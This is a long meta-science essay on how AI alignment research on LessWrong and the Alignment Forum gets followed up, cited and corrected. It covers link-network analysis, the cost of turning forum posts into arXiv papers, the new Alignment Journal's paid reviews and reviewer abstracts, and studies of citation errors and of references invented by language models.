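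A more basic problem is that Navaie's pilot measured whether others had checked a claim by the time the paper appeared, not whether they did so afterwards. A paper usually comes out before anyone has tried to replicate it, so it can't cite the attempt. The ten papers were also about training methods, safety tests, robustness and the inner workings of models, so we can't use them to estimate how often anyone checks a conceptual argument.

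Replication doesn't seem to be common after publication either. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* (2026) announces plans for a team to replicate empirical safety papers, on the grounds that nobody had done this systematically. Some failed replications may also stay private. One LessWrong user reported that a paper with over 100 karma there had turned out to be mostly false, but a commenter complained that the report gave no examples. If critics don't name the paper, no pingback will lead its readers to the criticism.

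### Methods from other networks

Matt Brooks analyzed who responds to whom on the EA Forum, using posts and comments from 2024 and 2025. Each comment counted as a link from the commenter to the post's author. Brooks ran PageRank on this network, so authors scored highly if they got comments from people who also got many comments.

The top author was Toby Tremlett, who manages the forum's content. Vasco Grilo, a prolific individual author, scored 8.9 times as high as Open Philanthropy, which came 37th despite being one of effective altruism's largest funders. These results fit a measure of who gets attention in comment threads much better than a measure of influence.

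To adapt the method to alignment posts, you would rank posts instead of authors and use hyperlinks instead of comments. You would also have to allow for age, because posts mostly link to earlier posts, which tends to give older posts higher scores. Suppose a 2024 post links only to a 2022 post, which links only to a 2020 post. If d in the PageRank formula is 0.85, the 2022 post scores 1 + 0.85 = 1.85 times as much as the 2024 post. The 2020 post scores 1 + 0.85 × 1.85, or about 2.6, times as much as the 2024 post.

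The 2020 and 2022 posts are each linked to once, but the 2020 post scores higher because the post linking to it has also been linked to. This is useful if the 2022 post built on the 2020 one, since it gives the original author some credit for later work. But the 2020 post still gets the highest score if both links are passing mentions. It would be safer to compare posts only with others from the same year, and to read a sample of the links first.

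Computer scientists have studied links between blog posts for nearly two decades. Leskovec, McGlohon and colleagues used these links to trace how information spreads from one blog to another in *Cascading Behavior in Large Blog Graphs* (2007), and also asked whether the popularity of old posts falls exponentially. The same question is worth asking about alignment posts, because a conceptual argument that people still link to after five years has probably been more useful than one that got all its links in the first week.

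Researchers have to be careful about which links they keep. *A data-driven analysis to question epidemic models for citation cascades* (2013) describes a collection of French-language blogs over five months, with 1,079,195 links. After the researchers removed blogs' links to themselves, links to pages outside the collection, and apparent errors, only 20,885 links (about 2%) remained among 461,134 posts. Even if each led to a different post, at least 95% of the posts had no links from other blogs in the collection.

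This figure doesn't apply to the Alignment Forum, where a small group of people write about the same problems and can link to work that is many years old. Some of the cleaning rules wouldn't apply either. The researchers treated a link from an older post to a newer one as an error, but on LessWrong such a link can be a deliberate correction, like the ones Turner apparently added to old posts. Excluding these links would remove some of the clearest cases of an author changing their mind.

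### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

In 2023, Soares argued on LessWrong that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled researchers wouldn't finish the work in about a quarter of the time. Each new person able to lead research seems to start in a new direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had research programs that didn't help each other, and John Wentworth's arrival hadn't sped up either of them much. Soares had tried several ways to get such people to lead work in the same direction and failed.

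Soares thought researchers were pursuing separate approaches because their intuitions differed, not because of bad habits. There are a great many possible approaches to alignment, and in Soares's view most people can't make progress without an intuition to guide them. The few who have a promising intuition rarely have the same one. Soares thought this was healthy and probably normal for a new field, but worried about how long it would take. If every approach took exactly 30 years to succeed, having more people each try a different one wouldn't produce a solution any sooner.

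A commenter objected that research projects don't take a fixed amount of time. If the time a project needs is random and follows an exponential distribution with an average of 30 years, a project that hasn't yet succeeded always has the same chance of succeeding in the next year. With n people working independently, the first success then takes 30/n years on average, so ten people would need three years, the same as if their work added up perfectly.

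This is correct, but it assumes that a project is as likely to succeed in its first year as in its twentieth. Suppose instead that every approach needs at least ten years of groundwork, followed by a random period that averages 20 years. The first of ten independent projects would then succeed after 10 + 20/10 = 12 years on average, and even with a thousand projects it would take just over ten. Independent work still helps a lot, but it can't remove the years of groundwork that every project needs, which is what worried Soares.

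Soares's claim is about how fast the field can solve its main problem, not how often people build on posts. Researchers can constantly link to one another's posts without stacking. Soares's exchange with Turner, for example, didn't combine their research programs. Researchers can also benefit from earlier work without joining it. Another commenter pointed out that newcomers can read what others have tried and avoid spending years on the same ideas, even if they reject all of them.

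Soares was also talking about a handful of research leaders, and explicitly excluded incremental work that was unlikely to change the field's prospects. But most follow-up is probably incremental, and it can improve an argument without bringing the field closer to a solution. Soares knew many of the leading researchers and had tried to get them to work together, so the account is good evidence about them but much weaker evidence about other forum writers.

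Even among prolific authors there are partial exceptions. Soares mentioned that a researcher called Diffractor seemed to have helped Vanessa Kosoy's work along. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, second and third on Kirchner's list of authors on foundations, wrote *Embedded Agency* together, though they worked at the same institute.

### Two complaints about incentives

One commenter agreed with Soares that the problem was mostly due to the subject, but thought LessWrong's culture made it worse. In this commenter's view, people there would rather reinvent an idea and formalize it in their own way than read what others have written, because reinventing is more fun and earns more karma. Academic researchers don't enjoy literature reviews either, but journals require them to show how their work relates to earlier work. The commenter thought forum members could have understood agency several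 years sooner by building on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

A researcher who publishes mainly on arXiv thought the forums rewarded people much more for explaining what is wrong with somebody else's framework than for developing a useful new one, though both can contribute to a young field. After about 20 such critiques, you can predict how the next one will go. The researcher compared the authors to crabs in a bucket, pulling each other down, and had noticed much less of this in academic-style papers.

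Both complaints could be true of different posts, but they would affect a link count in opposite ways. Someone who reinvents an idea without knowing about the original won't link to it, while someone who attacks a framework usually will, and a detailed objection is a form of follow-up. The second complaint is therefore that people criticize earlier posts when they could be extending them or developing something new, not that they ignore them.

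So far, both claims are impressions from people who gave no figures and didn't much like the forum as a place to do research. You could test the claims with a sample of posts. If reinvention is common, experts should be able to find many posts that repeat an earlier argument without linking to it. If criticism crowds out other kinds of follow-up, objections should greatly outnumber extensions and tests among posts that link to earlier ones.

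### Discussion that moved elsewhere

Some follow-up never reaches the forums. In 2019, after a retreat with many alignment researchers, independent researcher Wei Dai reported that the vast majority of them posted and commented little or not at all. Dai hadn't had a chance to ask them why, but Dai's post, *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, lists some guesses, such as harsh criticism, downvotes, slow replies and the extra effort of writing. Several people gave their own reasons in the comments.

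Rohin Shah and Turner discussed a post in long public comments, then switched to private messages. Shah estimated that they came to understand each other about five times faster after the switch. This was mainly because they could reply immediately, and partly because Shah could make a claim without justifying it and explain only the parts Turner disagreed with.

The speed made the discussion harder for other readers to follow. Shah doubted that even the participants would understand the messages two months later. Shah later posted a summary of the discussion, so its conclusions became public, but anyone who counted comments or links would have missed most of the exchange. Other conversations may not have left even a summary. Dai knew of a private mailing list run by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and another participant mentioned private Google Docs.

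Shah also had few people to talk to on the forums. Most of the audience seemed to share assumptions that Shah didn't, including a strong focus on extremely intelligent systems and on precision. Shah discussed research with colleagues at CHAI instead. Another researcher avoided the forums because karma affected their sense of which research was worth doing, and they didn't want to drift toward the average taste of LessWrong's users. If people with unusual views are more likely to leave, the remaining posts will make the field look more united than it is, and the regulars may miss the objections that would be most useful to them.

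One participant suggested that researchers hire a secretary to take notes on their conversations, since they could then blame the secretary for any errors. Another had heard the objection that anyone able to write good summaries would soon be able to do more important work.

These accounts show that a link count would miss some careful follow-up, but they don't show how much. "Five times faster" is one person's estimate from one conversation. Shah also said later, in the discussion about reviewing alignment posts, that most of their comments went to authors privately, so the two accounts aren't independent. Dai's observation covers more people, but they were all at the same retreat, and the field has grown and changed a great deal since 2019.

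### Work that did accumulate

Dai's *Forum participation as a research strategy*, published in July 2019, gave a much more positive account. Dai admitted feeling embarrassed when asked what an independent researcher did all day, because the answer was mostly commenting on other people's posts. But Dai's best ideas, the post said, had come from doing this on forums and mailing lists, and Dai recommended that other researchers try it.

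One of those ideas was updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for every situation it might face and sticks to it even after learning which situation it is in. Dai described the theory as a combination of partial ideas already circulating. Some of Dai's other posts began as comments, when an argument against one post turned out to apply more widely. A contest also led Dai to catch up on Armstrong's posts about "counterfactual oracles", AI systems designed to answer questions as if nobody would read the answers. Dai had not been following that research, so prizes may prompt follow-up that wouldn't otherwise happen.

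Dai's account is good evidence that forum discussion can produce new work, because Dai could remember where the ideas came from. It also shows why links would give an incomplete picture. An idea that combines fragments from many conversations may have no single post to link to. And when an author expands their own comment into a post, the link to that comment is a self-link, even though someone else's post prompted the comment.

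Dai acknowledged possibly being an extreme outlier in finding comments so easy to write. A commenter also objected that in many fields ideas are common, and the most useful thing someone can do is show that one works, which often takes much more solitary work than writing a post or comment. Dai agreed that the advice wouldn't suit everyone.

In a more recent example, from 2025, researchers studied "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained to do something narrowly bad, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. A LessWrong post listed open problems on the subject. *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, part of a survey of that year's AI safety research, says this agenda "quickly led to a stream of exciting work".

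The surveyors had gone through a year of research, so their judgment deserves more weight than a casual impression. But it is only one line long, and some of the follow-up work would probably have happened anyway, since the original finding was surprising and easy to investigate. A list of experiments to run on existing models is also easier to take up than an argument about systems that don't exist yet.

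Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* reports that its surveyors tried to include early-stage work but mostly captured things "you can write a paper on already". They would easily notice an agenda that led to a series of papers, but could much more easily miss a conceptual post that three people had improved in the comments, especially if none of them wrote a paper about it.

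## Moving forum posts into papers and journals

Citation indexes and surveys of the field find papers much more easily than posts, so some authors try to get their posts into the formal record. A post can get there by several routes:

| Route | Work for the post's author | What a scholarly index can record |
|---|---|---|
| Someone cites the post in a paper | None | The reference, but often no entry for the post itself |
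| The author puts the post on arXiv or a similar site | Reformatting, and sometimes much more | A preprint with its own authors, date and citation count |
| The author rewrites the post as a new paper | Often 100 hours or more | The paper, but not the links to the original post |
| A journal or conference accepts the paper | All of that, plus answering reviewers | A final version, usually with a DOI (an identifier that still works if the web address changes) |

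### Papers that cite posts

A paper can cite a forum post like any other source. For example, the Alignment Journal, a new journal for the field, has reprinted the abstract of Abram Demski's "Communication & Trust", which cites Wei Dai's 2009 LessWrong post on updateless decision theory. The abstract also cites a paper from 2025, 16 years after the post, for the first published proofs that an agent using the theory would choose it over its rivals.

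The LessWrong page for *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) includes hidden tags for the title and author, in a format that scholarly indexes can read. But the author tag gives only "evhub", Evan Hubinger's username, so an index would have to match it to the full name on Hubinger's papers. The page has no such tags for the date, a DOI or references. A journal article's page usually has all of these. The *PLOS Biology* page for *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes of a scientist-designed peer-review model* (Krummel, 2026) is one example. Software that relied on the tags could connect Krummel's article to earlier work, but could not identify the posts Hubinger had used.

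Nobody seems to have published a count of papers that cite forum posts. Searching the reference lists of alignment papers for the forums' web addresses would be a start, but it would miss references that give only an author and title. The count could also mislead, because it would include the maze paper even though the forum posts that paper cites aren't the shard theory posts that suggested the experiment.

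### The case for arXiv

In 2022 an Alignment Forum post urged authors to put more of their work on arXiv. It argued that a preprint is easier to find through academic search, reaches people who don't read the forums, and collects citations that indexes can count. Citations can lead to more citations, because researchers are more likely to read a paper that others have already cited. The post also expressed hope for useful feedback from outside the alignment community.

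The post said that most LessWrong posts shouldn't be on arXiv, and that the benefits of putting them there are largest when the intended audience is wider than LessWrong's readers. For essays that don't suit arXiv, it suggested outlets ranging from the website Towards Data Science to *MIT Technology Review*. Those could bring in more readers, but would do less to make a post part of the research literature.

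The best evidence in the comments came from a co-author of a paper on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. The paper began as a forum post by Scott Garrabrant. Other papers cited it seven times in its first year and 50 more times after that. The same commenter had helped turn two other forum posts into preprints. About a year after they went up, Google Scholar had recorded no citations of either. The Goodhart paper may have done better because the problem it describes comes up in many fields. We don't know how many of the 57 citations the post would have received on its own.

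### What conversion costs

According to the original post, submitting to arXiv can take less than an hour if everything goes well, and a mathematician with 28 papers there reported that it usually took under 15 minutes. Both estimates are for work that already looks like a paper. First-time submitters may also need an endorsement from someone who has published on arXiv.

Another commenter set a much higher bar, suggesting as a rule of thumb that a post that took less than 300 hours of work probably doesn't belong on arXiv. The commenter also advised using the standard format of a major conference and said conceptual pieces should usually go in arXiv's section on computers and society. Submitting many unsuitable posts, the commenter warned, would annoy arXiv's moderators, who had told some professors that they would probably reject work at the level of an undergraduate team project.

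Several authors described what had happened to their own work:

| Work | Time or money spent on conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Post on Goodhart's law | About 100 hours, including new material | On arXiv |
| Post on why people work on agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they should reason) | About 109 to 149 hours | On arXiv |
| Series on modeling the risks of advanced AI | A few dozen hours and a couple of thousand dollars for editing | On arXiv |
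| Post on "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly generalizes long after memorizing its training data | About $200 for formatting | arXiv rejected it twice |
| "Intro to brain-like AGI safety" | Payment to someone who wrote conversion software | arXiv rejected it |

The agent foundations post has the most reliable figures because its author kept a log. Writing the post took less than 20 hours, though most of the reading and thinking had happened during an earlier project. Converting it into a paper took the author 89 hours and a collaborator between 20 and 60 more. The total was probably closer to 150, which surprised the collaborator. The conversion therefore took at least five times as long as writing the post.

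Much of that time improved the work. The collaborator thought the extra text, figures and citations were valuable, but that changing to a more scholarly style and struggling with margins and diagram software were not. Software could take over much of the formatting, but someone who knows the subject still has to find the earlier work and explain how the post relates to it.

The grokking post first went to arXiv as a PDF printout, and the moderators replied that they didn't accept blog posts. Several people blamed the formatting, since one of the moderators had apparently liked the analysis. But arXiv also rejected a second, properly typeset version. The post's author concluded that posting to arXiv wasn't as easy as people said, though it might still be worth the effort.

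arXiv rejected Steven Byrnes's much-linked series on brain-like AGI without explaining why. Byrnes thought the reason might be the single-column layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, or the unusual mix of subjects. He put the series on OSF, another preprint site, instead.

The agent foundations paper took well under 300 hours, even with the conversion, so the 300-hour rule doesn't describe what arXiv accepts. One commenter pointed to alignment papers that arXiv had accepted despite mediocre formatting. These cases come from people who chose to comment, so they don't show how often arXiv rejects papers, but they suggest that a forum author can't count on a quick or predictable result.

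LessWrong could make it easier to turn posts into papers. One of its developers had nearly finished a feature that would turn posts into academic-looking PDFs, but shelved it after running into a problem. Authors asked for an editable file instead, so they could change the wording for an academic audience. Someone else suggested that other people could choose, format and submit the best posts, so authors would have to do nothing. That would work for formatting, but a stranger would have trouble adding the missing literature without the author's help.

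### Publish or carry on posting

In 2023 a computer science academic argued on the Alignment Forum that researchers outside universities should publish at machine learning conferences. The academic had heard them make several excuses, including that they could already talk to everyone they wanted to, didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, and were too busy to learn. The academic replied that they were missing people they had never met, some of whom might have useful expertise, and half-seriously suggested that funders should require these researchers to produce work that outsiders could assess.

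The academic also offered the cynical explanation that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because anyone interested in their subject has to come and talk to them. Commenters found this implausible, since anyone can follow a link to a forum post. One added that researchers who publish only on LessWrong make it easier for others to take their ideas without credit. A simpler explanation is that academic writing is boring and frustrating, so people exaggerate its drawbacks.

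A researcher who draws on neuroscience to study alignment gave the most detailed defense of not publishing. The researcher argued that getting results into a conference could halve the time some people have for research and explaining it to colleagues, and could do more harm if they start choosing projects that conferences will accept. Academics also have bad incentives, such as splitting one result into several papers or making it sound more original than it is. The researcher had no peer-reviewed alignment papers after two years of full-time work, but believed that far more neuroscientists knew the ideas than would have if the same effort had gone into papers. People who had published peer-reviewed papers sometimes said that this researcher might be the first person, apart from collaborators and referees, to read their work closely.

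Someone who writes for both journals and forums replied that it is easy to mistake unreviewed work for progress, when reviewers might find it incomplete or "duplicative of work you're unaware of". The critic found that writing for reviewers required clearer thinking. They admired how actively the neuroscience researcher sought out experts, but considered that very unusual. They thought a conventional publication was an easier way for most people, especially those without a PhD, to get outsiders to take them seriously.

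The critic also argued that authors publish too few papers because they consider only the benefit to themselves when deciding whether a paper is worth the work. Most of the benefit goes to other people, who can build on the paper. This argument is sound, but it also applies to forum posts, since a clear post helps strangers too and takes far less time to write.

The two sides were closer than they seemed, because the critic recommended starting with arXiv, which makes work citable without peer review. Authors could also submit the paper to a journal, use the reviewers' comments, and then decide whether to finish the process. But posting to arXiv does little to prevent duplicated work. The Goodhart paper's co-author posted another paper there proposing a safety method, unaware that other researchers' work had already superseded it, and later regretted posting it. That paper had never been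 on the forum, where a reader might have pointed this out.

The dispute is about two different benefits. A preprint gives later authors something stable to cite, but only a knowledgeable reader can tell the author that somebody has already tried the idea. Turning a post into a paper helps a little with finding earlier work, because the author has to search the literature to write the reference list. Neither side gave figures for how often forum posts duplicate earlier work.

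About two years later, a reviewer of the academic's post for LessWrong's Annual Review said there had been significant movement toward academic publishing, but that the advice was still neglected.

### A journal for work that conferences don't want

The Alignment Journal is an attempt to provide the knowledgeable reader. Its managing editors are Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, one of the two creators of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. The editors announced the journal in early 2026 and published detailed plans for it in April.

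In their plans, the founders criticize every existing place to publish alignment work. They say traditional journals are slow and often lack knowledge of the field, while machine learning conferences overemphasize short-term improvements in what models can do. The forums are very fast, and a few papers there attract close scrutiny, but feedback is "extremely uneven and illegible", and work often gets no deep expert review unless it is among the most popular. The founders gave no figures for this, and they have an obvious interest in finding a gap. Still, their criticism of the forums fits Rohin Shah's complaint that forum commenters rarely go through an argument in detail.

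By September the Alignment Journal had said that a submission's main claim should still matter if you remove any particular model, dataset or benchmark. Theorems and "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong" both qualify. Strict novelty isn't essential, so a paper that brings together ideas from scattered posts could be accepted if it offered real insight. The journal also wants negative results, including counterexamples and refutations of published work, which would give critics a formal place for objections that now appear in comment sections.

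Many forum posts still wouldn't qualify for the journal. Editors will reject research agendas and position essays without review unless they contain a strong technical or conceptual contribution. When the journal was first announced, a commenter asked whether it would take speculative philosophy that wasn't yet clear even to its author. A founder answered that a new technical journal would be taking a risk by publishing in fields with less objective standards. The journal's later scope includes moral philosophy, but it probably wouldn't accept a half-formed idea.

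A paper must be correct, offer insight, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Reviewers may struggle to agree on the last requirement. In Krummel's pilot, which collected 162 reviews of scientific manuscripts, reviewers scored quality and impact separately, and their quality scores were more consistent. Judging impact could be even harder in alignment, where researchers disagree about which problems matter.

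The journal requires authors to first post their paper on arXiv or one of four other preprint sites, which don't include LessWrong or OSF's general site. The editors can make exceptions for kinds of paper that the appropriate site doesn't accept. An author whose post arXiv has rejected would probably need to rewrite it or ask for an exception.

In return, the author gets a version that won't change. Each published paper will have a DOI, and nobody can publish the same work in another journal or conference. The founders hope to publish quickly so that later authors all cite the same version. This would solve the split that arXiv creates for forum posts, where some people link to the post and others cite the preprint, so neither count is complete.

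### Paying reviewers and publishing their assessment

The Alignment Journal proposed to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 per paper. Under one possible schedule, the journal would pay $100 plus $20 per page, double that amount for an excellent review, and then add $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would earn $100 + 20 × $20 + $100 = $600.

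The founders think it reasonable to spend an average of about $3,000 per paper on reviewers. They compare this with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical US research paper costs to produce, so review would add 1.5% to 6% to the cost. Reviewing most forum writing at that rate would still be too expensive. Reviewing just 1% of the posts LessWrong published in 2024 would cost about $145,000.

The founders also worry that paying reviewers might weaken people's willingness to review for the good of the field, cause arguments over what counts as an excellent review, or tempt editors to favor their friends. Some government researchers and foreign students can't accept the money, though the journal plans to let reviewers send it to a charity. The founders are prepared to change the payments or drop them.

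The more unusual idea is the reviewer abstract, a short public assessment that appears beside the authors' abstract. One of the reviewers writes it, for an extra $300 under the proposed schedule. It should describe the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relationship to earlier work, and help readers decide whether to read the rest. Readers can't tell from a reference list whether the paper overturned an earlier result or slightly extended it.

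Reviewer abstracts might also suit people like Shah, who found it much easier to send comments to authors privately than to make them public. The journal keeps the discussion between authors and reviewers confidential by default, so only the abstract has to make sense to outside readers. Whoever writes the abstract can reuse text from the whole discussion and choose whether to sign it.

But readers will see these assessments only for papers the journal accepts. Authors who can't agree with the reviewers and editors on the wording can withdraw their paper, and then nothing appears. When the journal rejects a paper, its authors can publish the discussion, and reviewers can post their own comments elsewhere. If nobody does, a reader who finds the original forum post won't know about any serious mistake that experts found in the argument.

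### The ODYSSEY trial

The founders tried both ideas at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in the ILIAD series on mathematical approaches to alignment. They offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 to whoever wrote the reviewer abstract. Each paper had about 2.5 reviews at an average of $300 each, so reviewing a paper cost roughly $850, including the abstract.

The reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors after the conference. This might mean that the journal should pay for the whole conversation, not just the first report. People might also work faster before a conference than after one, and the founders acknowledged that they couldn't separate the two explanations. The founders had expected authors and reviewers to argue about the abstracts, but there was very little conflict.

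As of April 2026 the founders hadn't yet made the payments or asked participants what they thought of them. The trial also had no group of unpaid reviewers for comparison. It showed that people would write reviewer abstracts and that authors would mostly accept them, but not that payment made the reviews better or faster.

The founders published three of the abstracts. They picked them to show the value of the format, so the others may be less informative.

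| Paper | What the authors' abstract covers | What the reviewer's abstract adds |
|---|---|---|
| John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, on when random neural networks behave like random functions | The result, and its use for a conjecture about the limits of understanding AI systems | The result is a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known ones, and the new conjecture extends an earlier one about reversible circuits |
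| Demski, on when an agent trusts its own future decisions | The earlier work behind the paper, and its new approach | The theorems need strong assumptions, and the approach suits some decision theories better than others |
| Aryeh Brill, on how general abilities might emerge as models grow | The model and its main predictions | Earlier work treated each task as either learned or not, while Brill models the tasks in more detail but doesn't explain why general abilities appear so suddenly |

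Two of the three reviewers explained how the paper differed from earlier work in a way the abstract hadn't. This might be especially useful to someone new to the field, who could otherwise mistake a modest extension for a completely new result. Demski had already named the main sources, so the third reviewer could concentrate on the assumptions. All three gave readers specific reasons for caution.

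AI could produce reviews much more cheaply. In a survey of the evidence, the Alignment Journal described a pilot in which AI reviewed all 22,977 papers that went to full review at a major AI conference, for less than $1 each. Participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with some of the largest differences in finding technical errors. But the AI was weak at judging novelty and significance, and only 13.8% of reviewers said it had changed their evaluation. Newer models may do better, but much of a reviewer abstract's usefulness comes from judging novelty, which requires the writer to know what came before.

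The journal plans to let reviewers use any AI tools they like. It may also give them a specialized AI report, but only after they have submitted their own, so that they don't all start from the same list of problems. According to the same survey, many tools can check whether a cited work exists, but tools that check whether it supports the author's claim had only just begun to appear.

### The first submissions

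In September 2026 the journal started inviting selected authors to submit. On October 22, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the LessWrong post *The Alignment Journal* that submissions were open to everyone. By then the journal had renamed reviewer abstracts "review summaries".

On that date the Alignment Journal's home page listed four papers under review and none as published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three, and the page invited readers to nominate themselves. The journal doesn't seem to have published a paper by early December. This isn't a sign of failure after only six weeks, since the founders' goal of about a month from submission to publication is ambitious and they had warned that it would take longer at first.

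Some of the submissions clearly follow up on earlier work. One proves, under weaker assumptions, the theorem that any sufficiently general agent must contain a model of its world. Another examines the fear that AI systems could cause a catastrophe by pursuing an imperfect version of human values. Yudkowsky made a well-known version of this argument in "Value is Fragile", a 2009 essay now on LessWrong. The new paper works out mathematical conditions under which the catastrophe would happen, so other people can check the proofs and question the assumptions.

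Reviewers could also assess a post without waiting for it to become a paper. In *Team Discussion* (2026), The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked its team whether to evaluate "How Well Does RL Scale?", a post in which Toby Ord used published charts to estimate how inefficient reinforcement learning is for language models. This would spare the author 100 hours of converting the post into a paper. The evaluation would need to identify the exact version of the post, because the author could respond to criticism by editing the text, and later readers would be unable to find the mistakes the review described.

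## Whether links do the work of formal citations

Turning a post into a paper is only worth the trouble if references do something that links don't. Both can credit a source, let readers check a claim and lead them to related work. A fair comparison has to use the references researchers actually write, which fall well short of the standards in style guides.

### Crediting a source

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL, 2026) calls a citation "a formal assertion of a relationship between works". People don't expect that much of a link, but many formal references don't express much of a relationship either. Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan (1975) studied the references in 30 theoretical physics papers and judged about 40% to be perfunctory, meaning that the reference acknowledged other work in the area but wasn't needed to understand the paper.

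A much larger survey had a similar result. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) reports what 9,380 authors from many fields said about 17,154 of their own citations. They said that 54% of the cited works had little or no influence on them. The true share could be higher, because people may not like to admit citing something they barely used. In an experiment within the survey, authors thought less of a paper if they saw that it had few citations. Karma could easily affect LessWrong readers in the same way.

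Nobody seems to have asked forum authors the same questions, so we can't say whether links are more perfunctory than references. But links are worth less to the people who receive them, because academic measures such as the h-index count only formal citations and many forum users write under pseudonyms.

Formal citations can also credit the wrong people. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) estimates that about 5% of citations in medical texts are to a secondary source, such as a review article, instead of the original research.

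### Checking a claim

Links are most useful when a reader wants to check something. One click opens the source, usually for free, whereas the reader of a paper may have to find the entry in the reference list, look it up and get past a paywall.

Many citation errors survive in papers. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies comparing statements in medical articles with their cited sources. It estimated that 25.4% of references had some error of content, and that 11.9% had a serious one, where the source didn't support the statement at all. In one study, researchers found a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome whose source never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error they found was a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

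The 2025 update covered 46 studies and about 32,000 citations. Its estimates were lower, at 16.9% for all errors and 8.0% for serious ones, because the method had changed. Papers often cite the same source several times, and the update allowed for this where the original studies hadn't. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new method to the 28 older studies, the estimate for all errors fell from 25.4% to 17.0%. They found no improvement over time.

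The update also found that authors cite each source an average of 1.56 times. In a paper with 50 references, about six statements (50 × 1.56 × 8.0%) would therefore have a source that doesn't support them. Individual studies varied widely, and error rates in other fields could be different. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) examined 13 million pairs of citing sentences and original claims. Most pairs scored around 3.5 out of 5 for how faithfully the sentence reflected the claim. A middling score can just mean that the author paraphrased, so these scores don't give an error rate.

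A newer problem is that language models invent references to works that don't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail to match, so the team measured how often this happened before language models were widely used and counted only the increase. They estimated that four large collections of papers would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025.

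By August 2025, about 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical papers, were invented. That is roughly a thirtieth of the rate of serious misquotation in medicine, so real sources that don't support the claims they are cited for are still a much more common problem. But invented references are quickly becoming more common. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, which found at least one invented reference in about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026, compared with one in 2,828 from 2023.

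Peer reviewers miss many invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyzes 100 of them in 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, where three to five reviewers had read each paper. Reviewers for the ACL's 2026 conference caught many others, but during final checks the organizers still found invented references in more than 100 accepted papers.

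Invented sources should be easier to catch on a forum, because a link to a nonexistent page fails when clicked. It is harder to notice when an author misdescribes a real post, and there seems to be no study of how often this happens on forums. Sometimes the original author objects, as Turner did when Soares criticized the diamond plan, and readers can see the objection on the same page.

### Finding earlier work

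Reference lists lead readers back to earlier work much better than links do, mainly because journals expect authors to survey that work and the forums don't. *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* includes an argument from late 2022 that the lack of citations on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum leads several people to work out the same results and makes it less clear what each post adds. Judging by the title, the author has since become less enthusiastic about related-work sections as the solution.

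Readers do want some of this kind of writing. Before the AI Alignment Forum launched, its team asked 34 test users how often they wanted to see different kinds of post. On a scale where 3 meant once every month or two and 4 meant once every week or two, summaries and clearer explanations of earlier alignment research averaged 3.7. The users wanted new theoretical research more often, at an average of 4.4, but they would probably still have welcomed more surveys than most authors feel like writing.

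Forum authors may also link too little to academic work from other fields, though the evidence is mostly complaints from readers. One reader pointed out that LessWrong's posts about "noticing" had renamed a millennia-old meditation technique. Some forum authors do draw heavily on outside research, and nobody seems to have counted how many posts cite any.

A long reference list can have its own bias. Zhao and colleagues compared papers that contained invented references with similar papers that didn't. Even among their real references, the papers with invented ones cited more productive and more highly cited authors. The team suspects that language models recommend people who are already prominent. If they are right, some reference lists increasingly reflect what a model suggested and not what the authors read. Forum authors use the same models, so their links could develop the same bias.

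### Finding later work

Later work is easier to find through links than through formal citations. The works in a paper's reference list are almost always older than the paper, so readers have to use an index to find out who has cited it since. On LessWrong, they can scroll down to a post's list of pingbacks.

Google Scholar covers far more of the academic literature than pingbacks do. Neither shows which later works found a mistake in an argument, so a reader who wants to know has to open each work that cites or links to it.

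### Carrying corrections

Formal citation is bad at spreading the news that a paper is wrong. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) studied 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that about 30% of 792 retracted articles were cited more after retraction than before.

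Authors acknowledge retractions more often in notorious cases, but most mistaken papers never become that famous. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier study of citations to Andrew Wakefield's paper connecting the MMR vaccine to autism, which *The Lancet* fully retracted in 2010. Authors acknowledged the retraction in about 72% of the citations from 2011 to 2018.

A forum author can correct a post after publication, so anyone who follows an old link can see the correction. Turner did this twice with the reward essay. Readers can also point out a mistake in the comments within hours of publication, without an editor's approval.

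Even then, somebody has to change the text. The AI Alignment Forum's FAQ recommends four introductory sequences to newcomers. One reader who followed this advice literally in late 2021 commented that the illustrated *Embedded Agency* was a confusing place to start and that there was much more worth reading. Another later said the list had become even more out of date. A member of the team agreed and offered to use a replacement paragraph if somebody wrote one, but the FAQ still has the old list.

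Correcting a post also doesn't correct the work that relied on it. Someone who built an argument on the first version of Turner's essay would have to hear about the change and decide to revise their own post. Authors who cite retracted papers have much the same problem.

### A forum instead of a journal

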